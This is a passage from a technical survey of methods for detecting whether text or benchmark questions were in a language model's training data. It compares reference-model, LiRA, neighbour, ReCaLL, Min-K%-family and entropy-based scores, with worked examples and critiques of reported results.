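| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 4.2% | 5.7% | 1.2% |
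| Trained on similar text from other collections | 4.8–4.9% | 6.5–6.6% | not tested |
| Trained on another part of the same collection | 18.9% | 13.9% | 11.7% |

Only the reference from the same collection gave a large improvement on all three. An auditor would need many clean questions from the same source as the benchmark to build such a reference, and would rarely have them.

In an earlier experiment, a reference model trained on text from a neighbouring field was enough to improve detection. Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, audited a model trained on hospital notes, using a reference trained on biomedical articles. Models of this kind fill in hidden words and give no direct probability for a whole text, so the researchers repeatedly hid 15% of its tokens, added up the losses on the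 hidden ones, and subtracted the same sum for the reference. They set the threshold at the value that would wrongly flag 10% of other texts from the same population. Subtracting the reference raised the AUC from 0.662 to 0.900, and the share of training texts caught from 15.6% to 79.2%.

Mireshghallah and colleagues also repeated the test with non-members from a different collection of medical notes. The AUC of the plain loss rose from 0.662 to 0.812 for the same model, while that of the corrected score changed only slightly, from 0.900 to 0.881. The plain loss evidently reflected differences between the two collections, and the reference removed much of that effect.

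A score corrected with a poor reference can detect contamination less well than the uncorrected loss. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* tested two reference-based scores on a model fine-tuned on benchmark questions with worked answers. One, which assumes access to the distribution of the training data, had an average AUC of 0.891 over six benchmarks. The other averaged 0.655, below the uncorrected loss at 0.755.

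### Many shadow models

A single reference model gives one estimate of each text's predictability but no indication of how far off that estimate might be. Carlini and colleagues addressed this in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* with the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which tests whether the audited model behaves more like models trained on the item or models trained without it.

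The auditor trains many shadow models, which imitate the audited model, on random samples of similar data. Half of them train on the item and half do not. For each, the auditor records the probability $p$ of the correct output and converts it to $\phi = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because values on this scale roughly follow a normal distribution, while probabilities and losses do not. The auditor then computes the mean and variance of $\phi$ for the exposed models ("in") and the unexposed ones ("out"), and compares how well each distribution fits the audited model's value:

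$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi_M;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi_M;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

A high likelihood ratio suggests that the model saw the text in training. The Neyman–Pearson lemma justifies using this ratio because, when the two distributions are known, no other test identifies more training texts at the same false-positive rate. LiRA only approximates this optimal test, since it reduces the whole model to a single number and estimates the distributions from a limited sample.

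The variances matter because some texts have more variable losses than others. Suppose that unexposed shadow models average a loss of 3.0 on each of two texts, and that the audited model's loss is 2.6 on both, a difference of −0.4. If the shadow models' losses have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the first text and 0.1 on the second, an unexposed model would have a loss that low about 21% of the time on the first but only about 0.003% of the time on the second, so only the second result is strong evidence of exposure. These standard deviations can't be estimated from a single reference.

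This version, called online LiRA, requires new shadow models for every new batch of items. The offline version uses only unexposed shadow models, which are trained in advance. In the offline test described in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), the auditor computes the probability that an unexposed model would have a $\phi$ at least as high as the audited model's, and classifies the item as a member if this probability is below the chosen false-positive rate. In Carlini and colleagues' tests at a 0.1% false-positive rate, the offline version's true-positive rate was at most 20% lower than the online version's.

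LiRA was tested on text with a small GPT-2 trained for 20 epochs (complete passes through the data) on half of a set of one million Wikipedia sentences. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, LiRA caught 1.4% of members with 256 shadow models, while the plain loss caught 0.1%, no better than guessing. An older method that subtracts the average loss of unexposed shadow models caught 1.1%, so most of LiRA's gain on text came from having a separate baseline for each item, and much less from modelling the spread. The gap between the two methods was wider on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where LiRA caught 8.4% and the older method 1.3%.

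LiRA's baseline can mislead if the shadow models differ from the audited model. In an image experiment, training the shadow models on data that didn't overlap with the audited model's did not weaken the attack, as long as the data came from the same distribution. Data from a different distribution lowered the true-positive rate even though the AUC rose, so an auditor who checked only the AUC would have thought the attack had improved.

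Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA deteriorates quickly with fewer than 64 shadow models, but few auditors could train even one copy of a large language model. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* trained many reference models, but most work on language models uses one. Mattern and colleagues call the single-reference score "LiRA" too, and *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* uses the name for the method of Mireshghallah and colleagues, which also has only one reference model. Results for "LiRA" on a language model may therefore involve no shadow models and no estimate of variance.

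### The audited model as its own baseline

An auditor can avoid the search for a reference by running the audited model on something slightly different. Mattern and colleagues compare a text with near copies of it, called neighbours:

$$\text{score}(x) = \text{loss}(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

Each neighbour $\tilde{x}_i$ differs from $x$ by a word or so. The auditor uses BERT, a masked-word model, to propose the replacements. If a word were masked completely, BERT could propose one that changes the meaning, since "bad" fits "The movie was ..." as well as "great". Mattern and colleagues therefore left the word in place and randomly blanked out 70% of its internal representation, so that BERT's suggestions still reflected the original. They kept the 100 most suitable single-word replacements, computed the audited model's loss on each, and subtracted the average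 from its loss on $x$.

If the original and its neighbours are equally natural, an unexposed model should have about the same loss on all of them. A much lower loss on the original suggests exposure. At a 1% false-positive rate, this test identified 8.3% of members among the news summaries, 7.4% among the tweets and 2.3% among the Wikipedia excerpts. It did better than every reference model except the one trained on text from the same collection.

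Comparing a text's loss with that of its neighbours assumes that the losses would be similar if the model had not seen the text. This assumption fails for set phrases. Replacing "never" in "better late than never" raises the loss of any competent model, so an unseen cliché would have a suspiciously low loss compared with its neighbours. An unseen arithmetic question with a worked answer has the same problem if a replacement makes the arithmetic wrong. Exposure to a text may also lower the loss on its neighbours, which share almost all its words. Subtracting the neighbours' loss then removes some of the evidence of exposure along with the effect of predictability.

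Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ReCaLL*, leave the text unchanged and alter what comes before it. The auditor joins several texts that the model did not train on into a prefix $P$, uses the same prefix for every item, and computes

$$\text{ReCaLL}(x) = \frac{\text{LL}(x \mid P)}{\text{LL}(x)} = \frac{\text{loss}(x \mid P)}{\text{loss}(x)}$$

where LL is the average log-likelihood, which is minus the loss. A high value suggests exposure. If the prefix raises the loss on a seen text from 2.0 to 2.4 and on an unseen one from 2.6 to 2.7, they score 1.20 and 1.04. Xie and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar context disrupts memorised predictions more than others, but they present this as a hypothesis.

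ReCaLL's results depended heavily on the test set. In WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia passages, the members are older than the models and the non-members are newer. ReCaLL's average AUC on it was about 0.90, compared with 0.64 to 0.68 for the plain loss. MIMIR takes members and non-members from the same sources, and ReCaLL averaged only 0.53 to 0.57 on it, close to guessing.

The prefix may explain much of this gap. It consisted of non-members from the test set, which in WikiMIA are recent Wikipedia passages. Such a prefix could help a model predict other recent passages, which would lower the scores of non-members whether or not the model had memorised anything. When Xie and colleagues instead used text from GitHub, a code-sharing site, as the prefix, the AUC for one model fell from 0.882 to 0.724 on the shortest passages. A classifier that used only the texts, without querying the language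 model, reached 0.987 on WikiMIA, higher than ReCaLL's 0.952. ReCaLL beat that kind of classifier on two other collections split by date, but by about one percentage point or less.

*Detecting Training Data of Large Language Models via Expectation Maximization* (2024) objects that choosing the prefix from known non-members in the test set gives ReCaLL an unfair advantage over methods without that information. Someone auditing a benchmark could write new questions for the prefix, but these would have to closely resemble the benchmark's questions, or the score could reflect differences in style between the two. CoDeC, which tests whole benchmarks for contamination, also uses the effect of added context.

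### Cost and current use

All these scores require the audited model's probabilities for a text that the auditor supplies. They differ in what else they need:

| Score | Further requirements | Runs of the audited model per text |
|---|---|---|
| zlib score | A compression program | 1 |
| DC-PDD | Token counts from a large public corpus | 1 |
| Reference model | One comparable model without exposure | 1 |
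| LiRA | Data and computing power to train dozens or hundreds of models | 1 |
| Neighbours | A model that proposes replacement words | About 100 |
| ReCaLL | A few similar texts known to be non-members | 2, one with a long prefix |

Most of these methods are still used as baselines for newer ones. *WildTrace* (2026), which evaluates detectors on data from later training stages, includes the zlib score, reference models and a comparison with a lowercase copy of the text. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) calls LiRA the primary benchmark for new membership inference methods. *JUMP* (2026) applies the difference between an audited model and a reference model to diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked positions.

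In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on several collections of text and compared thirteen existing methods on it. Their reference was the same model before fine-tuning. On six collections of synthetic text, the zlib score had an AUC between 0.56 and 0.61, less than 0.02 above that of the plain loss. DC-PDD did worse than the plain loss on five of the six. Dividing the fine-tuned model's loss by the reference's loss gave AUCs of 0.70 to 0.79 and did better than subtracting the reference's loss on every collection.

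Chen and colleagues also improved on the reference score. On one collection, fine-tuning lowered the loss by an average of 0.393 nats per token on members and 0.331 on non-members. Most of the drop therefore came from learning the collection's subject and style, which helped with unseen texts too. The loss on a few specialised terms fell enormously in both groups, and such extreme values can dominate an average. Chen and colleagues instead slide a window along the text and compute the share of windows in which the audited model's loss is lower than the reference's, however small the difference. They average this share over window sizes from 2 to 40 tokens. On that collection, the AUC rose from 0.703 for the ratio to 0.837, and the share of members caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 3.7% to 14.6%.

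These tests used texts of at least 512 tokens. Most benchmark questions are far shorter, so they contain fewer windows to count. If the reference is the audited model before fine-tuning, both carry the same traces of pretraining, so the score can detect a benchmark that entered during fine-tuning but not one that was already in the pretraining data.

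## Scores built from the least likely tokens

Methods that use reference models or neighbours need extra computation, and a good reference model is hard to find. Another family of scores needs only the audited model's own probabilities. These scores use the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities and ignore most of the text.

### Min-K% Prob

Any competent model finds most tokens in ordinary prose easy, whether or not it has seen the text. Unfamiliar names, odd numbers and unusual words are harder. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed that unseen text tends to contain a few tokens with very low probability, and that text from the training data is less likely to contain them. Their score, Min-K% Prob (usually shortened to Min-K%), averages the log-probabilities of the least likely K% of tokens. If $S_K(x)$ is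 the set of those tokens,

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|S_K(x)|}\sum_{x_t \in S_K(x)} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

A score closer to zero suggests exposure. With K at 100, the score is simply minus the loss.

Texts A and B, the ten-token texts from the first section, both had a loss of 0.92. With K at 20, the Min-K% score is the average log-probability of the two least likely tokens in each text. In A, these tokens have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.02, and their logarithms, −3.00 and −3.91, average −3.45. In B, every token has probability 0.4, so the score is −0.92. Min-K% therefore ranks B as more likely to have been in the training data, although the two texts have the same perplexity.

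That ranking is reliable only to the extent that the hypothesis behind it holds. If the auditor's copy of A had two misprints that the training copy lacked, A could score −3.45 even though the model had memorised the original.

Dropping the easy tokens reduces their influence on the score, but the auditor still doesn't know how probable the remaining tokens would have been without exposure. A cliché has few improbable tokens, so it still looks like training data even if the model never saw it. Zhang and colleagues, who designed DC-PDD, report that Min-K% tends to flag unseen text made up of common words. The score may also miss a random string that the model saw once in training, because its tokens may all remain improbable.

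### WikiMIA and the first results

Shi and colleagues built WikiMIA from Wikipedia pages about events, using dates to identify members and non-members for models with undisclosed training data. The non-members were 394 pages about events after the start of 2023, which older models could not have trained on. The members were 394 pages chosen at random from those created before 2017, since many models had trained on copies of Wikipedia. They removed lists and timelines, and cut the passages to 32, 64, 128 or 256 words. They also made a second version of the test with passages paraphrased by ChatGPT.

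Of the values tested for K (10, 20, 30, 40 and 50), 20 worked best on separate validation data with one LLaMA model. All of the paper's experiments used this value.

They tested five models with 2.8 to 66 billion parameters. Averaged over the original and paraphrased passages, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.72. Plain perplexity came second with 0.67, ahead of a smaller reference model (0.66), the zlib score (0.65) and neighbours (0.65). The 7.4% improvement over perplexity reported in the paper's abstract is relative, and the absolute difference in AUC is 0.05. Detection improved with model size and passage length. The passages' dates may also have helped, since Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Dataset Inference* that old and new Wikipedia text can differ enough to give Min-K% an AUC of about 0.7 when the model trained on neither.

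Shi and colleagues also tested benchmark items, without using dates to separate seen from unseen text. They continued training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 27 million tokens of ordinary pretraining text, into which they had inserted 200 items from each of four benchmarks. They compared these items with 200 held-out items from each benchmark. Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.86, against 0.84 for perplexity, a margin less than half as large as on WikiMIA.

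Both scores did well because the model had been trained on the items very recently and at a high learning rate, so each training step changed its weights a lot. When Shi and colleagues reduced the learning rate by a factor of ten, the AUC of Min-K% fell from 0.91 to 0.64 on BoolQ and from 0.80 to 0.59 on a set of common-sense questions.

### Min-K%++

A token with probability 0.05 can be a surprise or one of many reasonable continuations. Min-K% treats the two cases alike, because it uses only the probability of the actual token. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, compare that probability with those of the other candidates. They compute the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over the whole vocabulary, weighting each candidate by its probability:

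$$\mu_t = \sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

$$\sigma_t^2 = \sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \big(\log p(v \mid x_{<t}) - \mu_t\big)^2$$

Each token then gets a standardised score,

$$z_t = \frac{\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

and Min-K%++ is the average of the lowest K% of these. The mean $\mu_t$ is minus the token entropy $H_t$, so the numerator is the entropy minus the actual token's loss. It is negative when the actual token surprised the model more than the model expected to be surprised at that position.

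The table works this out for an actual token with probability 0.05 in two different distributions.

| Probabilities of the candidates | $\log p$ of actual token | Mean $\mu_t$ | Standard deviation $\sigma_t$ | $z_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.9, two at 0.05 | −3.00 | −0.39 | 0.87 | −3.0 |
| Five at 0.1, ten at 0.05 | −3.00 | −2.65 | 0.35 | −1.0 |

In the top row, the model gave most of its probability to a token other than the actual one. In the bottom row, it spread its probability over many tokens, and the actual token was only slightly less likely than the best candidates. Min-K% gives both tokens −3.00, but under Min-K%++ the top token is much stronger evidence against exposure.

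The same calculation shows that text B is more ambiguous than its Min-K% score suggests. If each of its tokens had probability 0.4, every token would score −1.22 with the remaining 0.6 on a single alternative, but +1.22 with that 0.6 spread evenly over sixty alternatives.

On WikiMIA, the gain of Min-K%++ over Min-K% depended heavily on the model. On 32-word passages, the AUC rose from 0.680 to 0.848 for LLaMA-13B but only from 0.663 to 0.703 for Pythia-6.9B. Both parts of the standardisation contributed. For LLaMA-13B, subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation gave an AUC of 0.773, and dividing without subtracting gave 0.750.

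The detector with the higher AUC sometimes caught fewer members at a low false-positive rate. For Pythia-12B on 32-word passages, Min-K%++ had an AUC of 0.723 and Min-K% had 0.681. But at a 5% false-positive rate, Min-K%++ caught 18.6% of members and Min-K% caught 23.0%.

### The argument from local maxima

Zhang, Sun and colleagues justify their score with an argument about training. It starts with data that vary continuously, such as the brightness of pixels. Let $\psi(x)$ be the slope of $\log p(x)$ along each dimension of $x$. Earlier work had proved that maximising the likelihood of $N$ training examples is closely related to minimising

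$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left[\frac{1}{2}\lVert\psi(x)\rVert^2 + \sum_i \frac{\partial \psi_i(x)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Minimising the squared slope pushes the slope towards zero. Minimising the other term, the sum of the curvatures along each dimension, pushes the curvature below zero. A point with zero slope and negative curvature is a local maximum, so training examples should end up at or near peaks of the likelihood, where a small change in any dimension makes the example less probable. As a check, single pixels were altered in pictures from an image generator's training data, and in the examples shown, the original pixel value had the highest likelihood.

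To apply this to language, they treat each position in the text as a dimension and the other candidate tokens as nearby values. A token from a training text should then be more probable than many alternatives, and perhaps the most probable.

This step is an analogy, since tokens are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts, which leaves no slope to measure. Replacing a token also changes the probabilities of all later tokens, and so the likelihood of the whole text, but $z_t$ depends only on the distribution at the token's own position.

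The argument also assumes that peaks distinguish training examples from unseen text. It gives a reason to expect peaks at training examples, but a model that has learned a language well will put peaks at many tokens of unseen sentences too. The test on pictures has the same weakness, because changing one pixel might also make an unseen photograph less likely. An auditor can use peaks to detect exposure only if they are more common in training text than in comparable unseen text, and it takes experiments to show whether they are.

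### Gap-K%

Kwak and Kim (2026), in *Gap-K%*, compare the actual token with the model's top candidate instead of the mean:

$$g_t = \frac{1}{\sigma_t}\,\log\frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{m_t}$$

Here $m_t$ is the probability of the top candidate, so the score is zero if the actual token was the model's top choice and negative otherwise. The argument for this score comes from the training update. A model computes a raw score for each candidate and converts these raw scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to the raw score of candidate $v$ is $p(v \mid x_{<t})$, minus 1 if $v$ is the actual token. Training therefore pushes down each wrong candidate in proportion to its probability, so it pushes hardest against confident wrong predictions. The same formula partly supports Min-K%, because the upward push on the actual token is $1 - p$, which is 0.98 for a token with probability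 0.02 and 0.1 for one with probability 0.9.

Kwak and Kim average $g_t$ over a sliding window of adjacent tokens before selecting the lowest K%. They use a window of six tokens for LLaMA models and three for the others, because these lengths gave nearly the best results. With this smoothing, a run of poorly predicted tokens affects the score more than an isolated one.

They argue that the gap penalises confident mistakes more heavily than Min-K%++ does, and they construct an example in which it does. But in the table above, the gap adds more penalty to the token from the flatter distribution, whose score falls by 1.0 (from −1.0 on Min-K%++ to −2.0), than to the confident mistake, whose score falls by 0.33 (from −3.0 to −3.33). When one candidate has nearly all the probability, the mean is already close to that candidate's log-probability, so replacing the mean with the maximum changes little.

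Their own tests also suggest that the gap alone is not enough. On 64-word WikiMIA passages with Pythia-12B, Min-K%++ had an AUC of 0.726. Replacing the mean with the top candidate's log-probability gave 0.723, adding only the smoothing gave 0.738, and doing both gave 0.748. Shuffling the tokens before smoothing removed most of the benefit, so the evidence seems to be spread across phrases.

Kwak and Kim also compared the scores across five models with 1.4 to 65 billion parameters. Each cell shows the average AUC on the original WikiMIA passages, followed by the share of members detected at a 5% false-positive rate.

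| Passage length | Loss | Min-K% | Min-K%++ | Gap-K% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 words | 0.657 / 16.3% | 0.670 / 20.1% | 0.757 / 22.6% | 0.778 / 29.7% |
| 64 words | 0.625 / 11.8% | 0.658 / 18.1% | 0.758 / 22.4% | 0.784 / 30.3% |
| 128 words | 0.666 / 17.1% | 0.705 / 18.3% | 0.748 / 21.6% | 0.774 / 24.6% |

Even the best of these scores missed about 70% of members or more at that false-positive rate.

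The advantage of Gap-K% is less clear on MIMIR, whose members and non-members come from the same sources. On MIMIR's Wikipedia passages with Pythia-12B, Kwak and Kim report an AUC of 0.586 for Gap-K% and 0.579 for Min-K%++. Zhang, Sun and colleagues had reported 0.611 for Min-K%++ with the same model and source. The two Min-K%++ results may differ because of the settings, since Kwak and Kim fixed K at 20 for both methods.

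### Max-K%

Max-K% averages the log-probabilities of the most likely K% of tokens instead of the least likely. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* credits it to Maini and colleagues. The idea is plausible because a model that has memorised a passage should give many of its tokens a probability close to 1. With K at 20, text A scores −0.11 and text B scores −0.92, so Max-K% ranks A as the more likely member, whereas Min-K% ranks B as more likely.

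Max-K% is weak because an ordinary text can also contain many near-certain tokens, such as the second halves of words and the ends of set phrases. If a fifth of its tokens are like this, the text scores close to zero whether or not the model trained on it. Kwak and Kim tested a similar choice with their own score and got an AUC of 0.542 from the highest-scoring fifth of the text, compared with 0.626 from a random fifth, 0.686 from the whole text and 0.748 from the lowest fifth.

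Results for fine-tuned models differ on which tokens best reveal training data. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model with a reference model on the least likely tokens, and finds that adding likelier tokens gradually weakens detection. But *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) reports an AUC of only about 0.51 for Min-K% and at most 0.55 for Min-K%++ on a medical model, and concludes that the model's memorisation is spread over the whole sequence.

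### Access and current use

All these scores require one run of the audited model per text. Min-K% and Max-K% use the probability of each token in the text. Min-K%++ and Gap-K% use the whole distribution at each position, so they cannot be computed exactly through an interface that returns only the few most likely candidates. Many proprietary models do not provide token probabilities (*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, 2026).

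Researchers still use Min-K% as a standard baseline. *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (2026) describes a competition to detect code files in training data, with Min-K% as one of three reference methods. There is good reason to ignore the easy tokens in code, because it contains a lot of boilerplate that any model predicts well. In *LaRA*, Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026) test both Min-K% and Min-K%++ on models trained by reinforcement learning, where they consider such output-based scores unreliable.

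### The threshold an auditor would need

A Min-K% score of −4.2 on a benchmark question means little until an auditor knows how unseen questions of the same kind score on the same model. To flag questions as contaminated with a 5% false-positive rate, the auditor would need to score many such unseen questions and set the threshold so that only 5% of them score above it.

Researchers who report only the AUC don't need to set a threshold, because the AUC depends only on how a detector ranks texts. Shi and colleagues give this reason for not setting one on WikiMIA. Measuring the true-positive rate at a 5% false-positive rate does require a threshold, but researchers usually set it using the test set's labelled non-members, which an auditor does not have.

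A detector can have a perfect AUC on each of two benchmarks even though no single threshold works for both. Suppose unseen trivia questions score between −6 and −5 and seen ones between −5 and −4, while unseen arithmetic problems score between −4 and −3 and seen ones between −3 and −2. The AUC is 1 on each benchmark, but a threshold of −5, which separates the trivia questions perfectly, would flag every arithmetic problem, seen or unseen.

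In *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2024) call the choice of threshold "an overlooked challenge". They tested detectors on Pythia models with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters, using text from the training and test portions of the models' public corpus. The threshold that best balanced true and false positives for each detector varied between subject areas, between samples from the same area and, for most detectors, with model size.

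Standardising the scores does not solve this, because it does not produce a universal threshold. If a text were sampled from the model itself, $z_t$ would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at every position, but people write benchmark questions, and some kinds of question are harder for a model to predict than others. Min-K%++ also averages only the lowest scores, so it would usually be negative even for text that the model had generated.

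Shi and colleagues set a threshold to look for copyrighted books in GPT-3's training data. Their validation set used 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised as members, and 50 books first published in 2023 as non-members. They took 100 excerpts from each book and chose the threshold that classified the most excerpts correctly. They then applied it to 100 other books from a collection of copyrighted works, and it flagged more than half of the excerpts in nearly 90 of them. The AUC on the validation set was 0.88, but all the non-members were new books, so the validation did not measure the false-positive rate on older books that GPT-3 had never seen, which could have been different.

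A benchmark auditor would do better with unseen questions from the same source, written at about the same time, but would need many of them. With 394 non-members, as in WikiMIA, about 20 texts lie above a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate. Kwak and Kim note that so few texts make the measured true-positive rate fluctuate. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, a thousand unseen questions would leave only one above the threshold.

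## Scores built from entropy and repeated answers

Min-K% and similar methods depend on the probability of the actual token. Other detectors use the model's uncertainty, either at each position in a text or across several answers to one question. Papers call both kinds of uncertainty "entropy" or "confidence", but the two measures can give conflicting results, and either can conflict with the probability of the actual token.

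### Probability, entropy and the spread of answers

Token entropy at a position depends only on the text before it. If an auditor replaces the next word with a misprint, the entropy stays the same, but the log-probability of the actual token falls sharply. For example, a model might give Canberra a probability of 0.9 and Sydney and Melbourne 0.05 each after "The capital of Australia is". If the text continues with "Sydney", the log-probability is −3.00, which would count against exposure under Min-K%. The entropy is only 0.39 nats because the model is confident in Canberra, and this would count in favour of exposure if the auditor took confidence as a sign of memorisation.

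To measure how much a model's whole answers vary, the auditor asks it the same question many times. The result depends on which answers count as the same. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) give the example of a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats if these count as three different answers, and 0.33 if the two that mean the same are merged. Their measure, semantic entropy, groups sampled answers that imply each other and computes the entropy over the groups. They designed it to predict whether a model's answers are correct, not to detect contamination.

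Token entropy and the spread of exact strings are mathematically linked. If $Y$ is a sampled answer to question $q$, then

$$H(Y \mid q) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t H_t\Big]$$

where the sum runs over the positions of the sampled answer. A model that is uncertain at many positions must therefore produce many different strings. It can still always reach the same answer, for instance by explaining a sum in dozens of wordings that all end in 12. The opposite can happen too. Suppose the first token is an even choice between two methods and the other 99 tokens are certain. The average token entropy is only 0.007 nats, yet the samples split into two groups that may have almost nothing in common. *Semantic Energy* (2025) likewise warns that token entropy may miss differences in meaning between responses. Its advantage is cost, since it needs only one generation, as *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification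 Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out.

### Surprising tokens

Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Adaptive Pre-training Data Detection for Large Language Models via Surprising Tokens*, combine token entropy with the probability of the actual token. Their method, SURP, looks for positions where the model is "certain but wrong". It assumes that these mistakes are less severe in text from the training data. With an entropy limit $\varepsilon$, and with $L_k$ as the $k$-th percentile of the text's own log-probabilities, the surprising tokens are

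$$S(x) = \{\,t : H_t < \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) < L_k\,\}$$

and the score is their average log-probability:

$$\text{SURP}(x) = \frac{1}{|S(x)|}\sum_{t \in S(x)} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

A score closer to zero suggests exposure. In text A from the first section, the two least likely tokens have probabilities of 0.05 and 0.02. Suppose the model put most of its probability on another token at the first position, but spread it evenly over fifty candidates at the second, for an entropy of 3.9 nats. With $\varepsilon = 2$ and $k = 20$, SURP keeps only the first token and scores −3.00, while Min-K% averages both and scores −3.45. The formula gives no score for a text with no surprising tokens.

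Zhang and Wu report these AUCs, among others:

| Model and text | Loss | Min-K% | SURP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B, WikiMIA, 32 words | 0.675 | 0.668 | 0.868 |
| LLaMA-13B, WikiMIA, 128 words | 0.678 | 0.715 | 0.830 |
| Pythia-12B, WikiMIA, 32 words | 0.654 | 0.681 | 0.698 |
| Pythia-12B, WikiMIA, 128 words | 0.658 | 0.707 | 0.710 |
| OLMo-7B, middles of books | 0.616 | 0.589 | 0.649 |

SURP's small gains over Min-K% on Pythia may come from the choice of settings. Zhang and Wu searched 20 entropy limits and 10 percentiles for the best combination, and note that a separate validation set could be used instead. Their highest entropy limit, 10 nats, excludes almost no tokens, since even a uniform distribution over 50,000 tokens has an entropy of 10.8 nats. At that limit SURP is practically Min-K%, so the best of the 200 combinations can hardly do worse than Min-K%. The gains on LLaMA are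 too large to explain this way. Min-K%++, which also uses the whole distribution, likewise improved far more on LLaMA than on Pythia.

The passages' dates may also have helped, since the members in both collections are older than the non-members. To check this, Zhang and Wu compared ordinary test sets with versions split by date, and concluded that the split gave no consistent advantage. The AUC fell from 0.793 to 0.734 on scientific papers, but it rose from 0.688 to 0.756 on Wikipedia, the source of WikiMIA.

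Selecting tokens by low entropy alone barely worked. On the middles of books, the best settings were an entropy limit of 2.5 nats and a probability cutoff at the 40th percentile. When Zhang and Wu kept the entropy limit but dropped the probability cutoff, the AUC fell to 0.52. *PDR* (2026) suggests a reason. Entropy is high at the start of a text and falls as context accumulates and makes prediction easier, for members and non-members alike. *PDR* therefore gives early tokens more weight, whereas an entropy limit like SURP's tends to exclude them.

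### Rényi entropy

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, pose a problem for scores based on the actual token. The model receives an image as a series of vectors, not as tokens from its vocabulary, so there is no actual token whose probability an auditor could look up. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models*, therefore use only the shape of the predicted distribution. They measure it with Rényi entropy, a family of measures with an adjustable order $\alpha$:

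$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log \sum_{v \in V} p(v)^\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary token entropy. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, it approaches $-\log \max_v p(v)$, which depends only on the top candidate. Small values of $\alpha$ give more weight to unlikely candidates. The table shows the effect on two distributions from the discussion of Min-K%++:

| Probabilities of the candidates | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = \infty$ |
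|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.9, two at 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Five at 0.1, ten at 0.05 | 2.68 | 2.65 | 2.59 | 2.30 |

MaxRényi-K% averages the Rényi entropy over the K% of token positions where it is highest. K = 100 covers the whole text, and K = 0 uses only the single highest value. A low score suggests that the model saw the text in training, assuming that models are more confident about data they have seen. In a model's own greedy output, every token is the model's most likely candidate, so MaxRényi-K% with $\alpha = \infty$ equals Min-K% with the sign reversed.

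On other text, this score ignores mistakes. In the example about Australia, it is the same whether the text continues with "Canberra" or "Sydney". Li and colleagues also define a version for text, ModRényi, that depends on the actual token $y$. For $\alpha = 1$ it is

$$-(1-p_y)\log p_y - \sum_{v \neq y} p(v)\log\big(1-p(v)\big)$$

averaged over positions. It gives 0.02 for "Canberra" and 4.92 for "Sydney".

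Li and colleagues predicted that scores based on the actual token would work better soon after exposure, and that scores based on the whole distribution would hold up better after further training. Their results for LLaVA, an open vision-language model, fit this prediction. On 64-word answers from its last training stage, the AUC was 0.988 for perplexity, 0.993 for ModRényi and 0.835 for the best MaxRényi-K% score. On 256-word WikiMIA passages, which LLaVA's underlying language model would have seen much earlier, the AUC was 0.582 for perplexity and 0.669 for the best MaxRényi-K% score. But the two tests also used different non-members, with text written by GPT-4 in the first and newer Wikipedia pages in the second, so the results do not isolate the effect of later training.

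To test images, Li and colleagues had the model describe each one and computed the entropy over the image, the instruction and the description. The best AUC for LLaVA was 0.743, on a set whose members were older Flickr photographs and whose non-members were uploaded in 2024. In *OpenLVLM-MIA*, Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on features of the same images, without querying LLaVA, and it reached 0.949. They also built a set of 6,000 images with members and non-members from matching sources and periods, and existing detectors performed close to chance on it. The earlier Flickr results are therefore weak evidence that Rényi entropy detects exposure.

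Li and colleagues also applied the score to GPT-4, which returned probabilities for only the top five candidate tokens. They assumed a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and divided the remaining probability evenly among the other 31,995. The score distinguished web images from AI-generated ones with an AUC of 0.815. GPT-4's training data are undisclosed, so this result could also reflect differences between the two kinds of image.

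### CDD: comparing repeated answers

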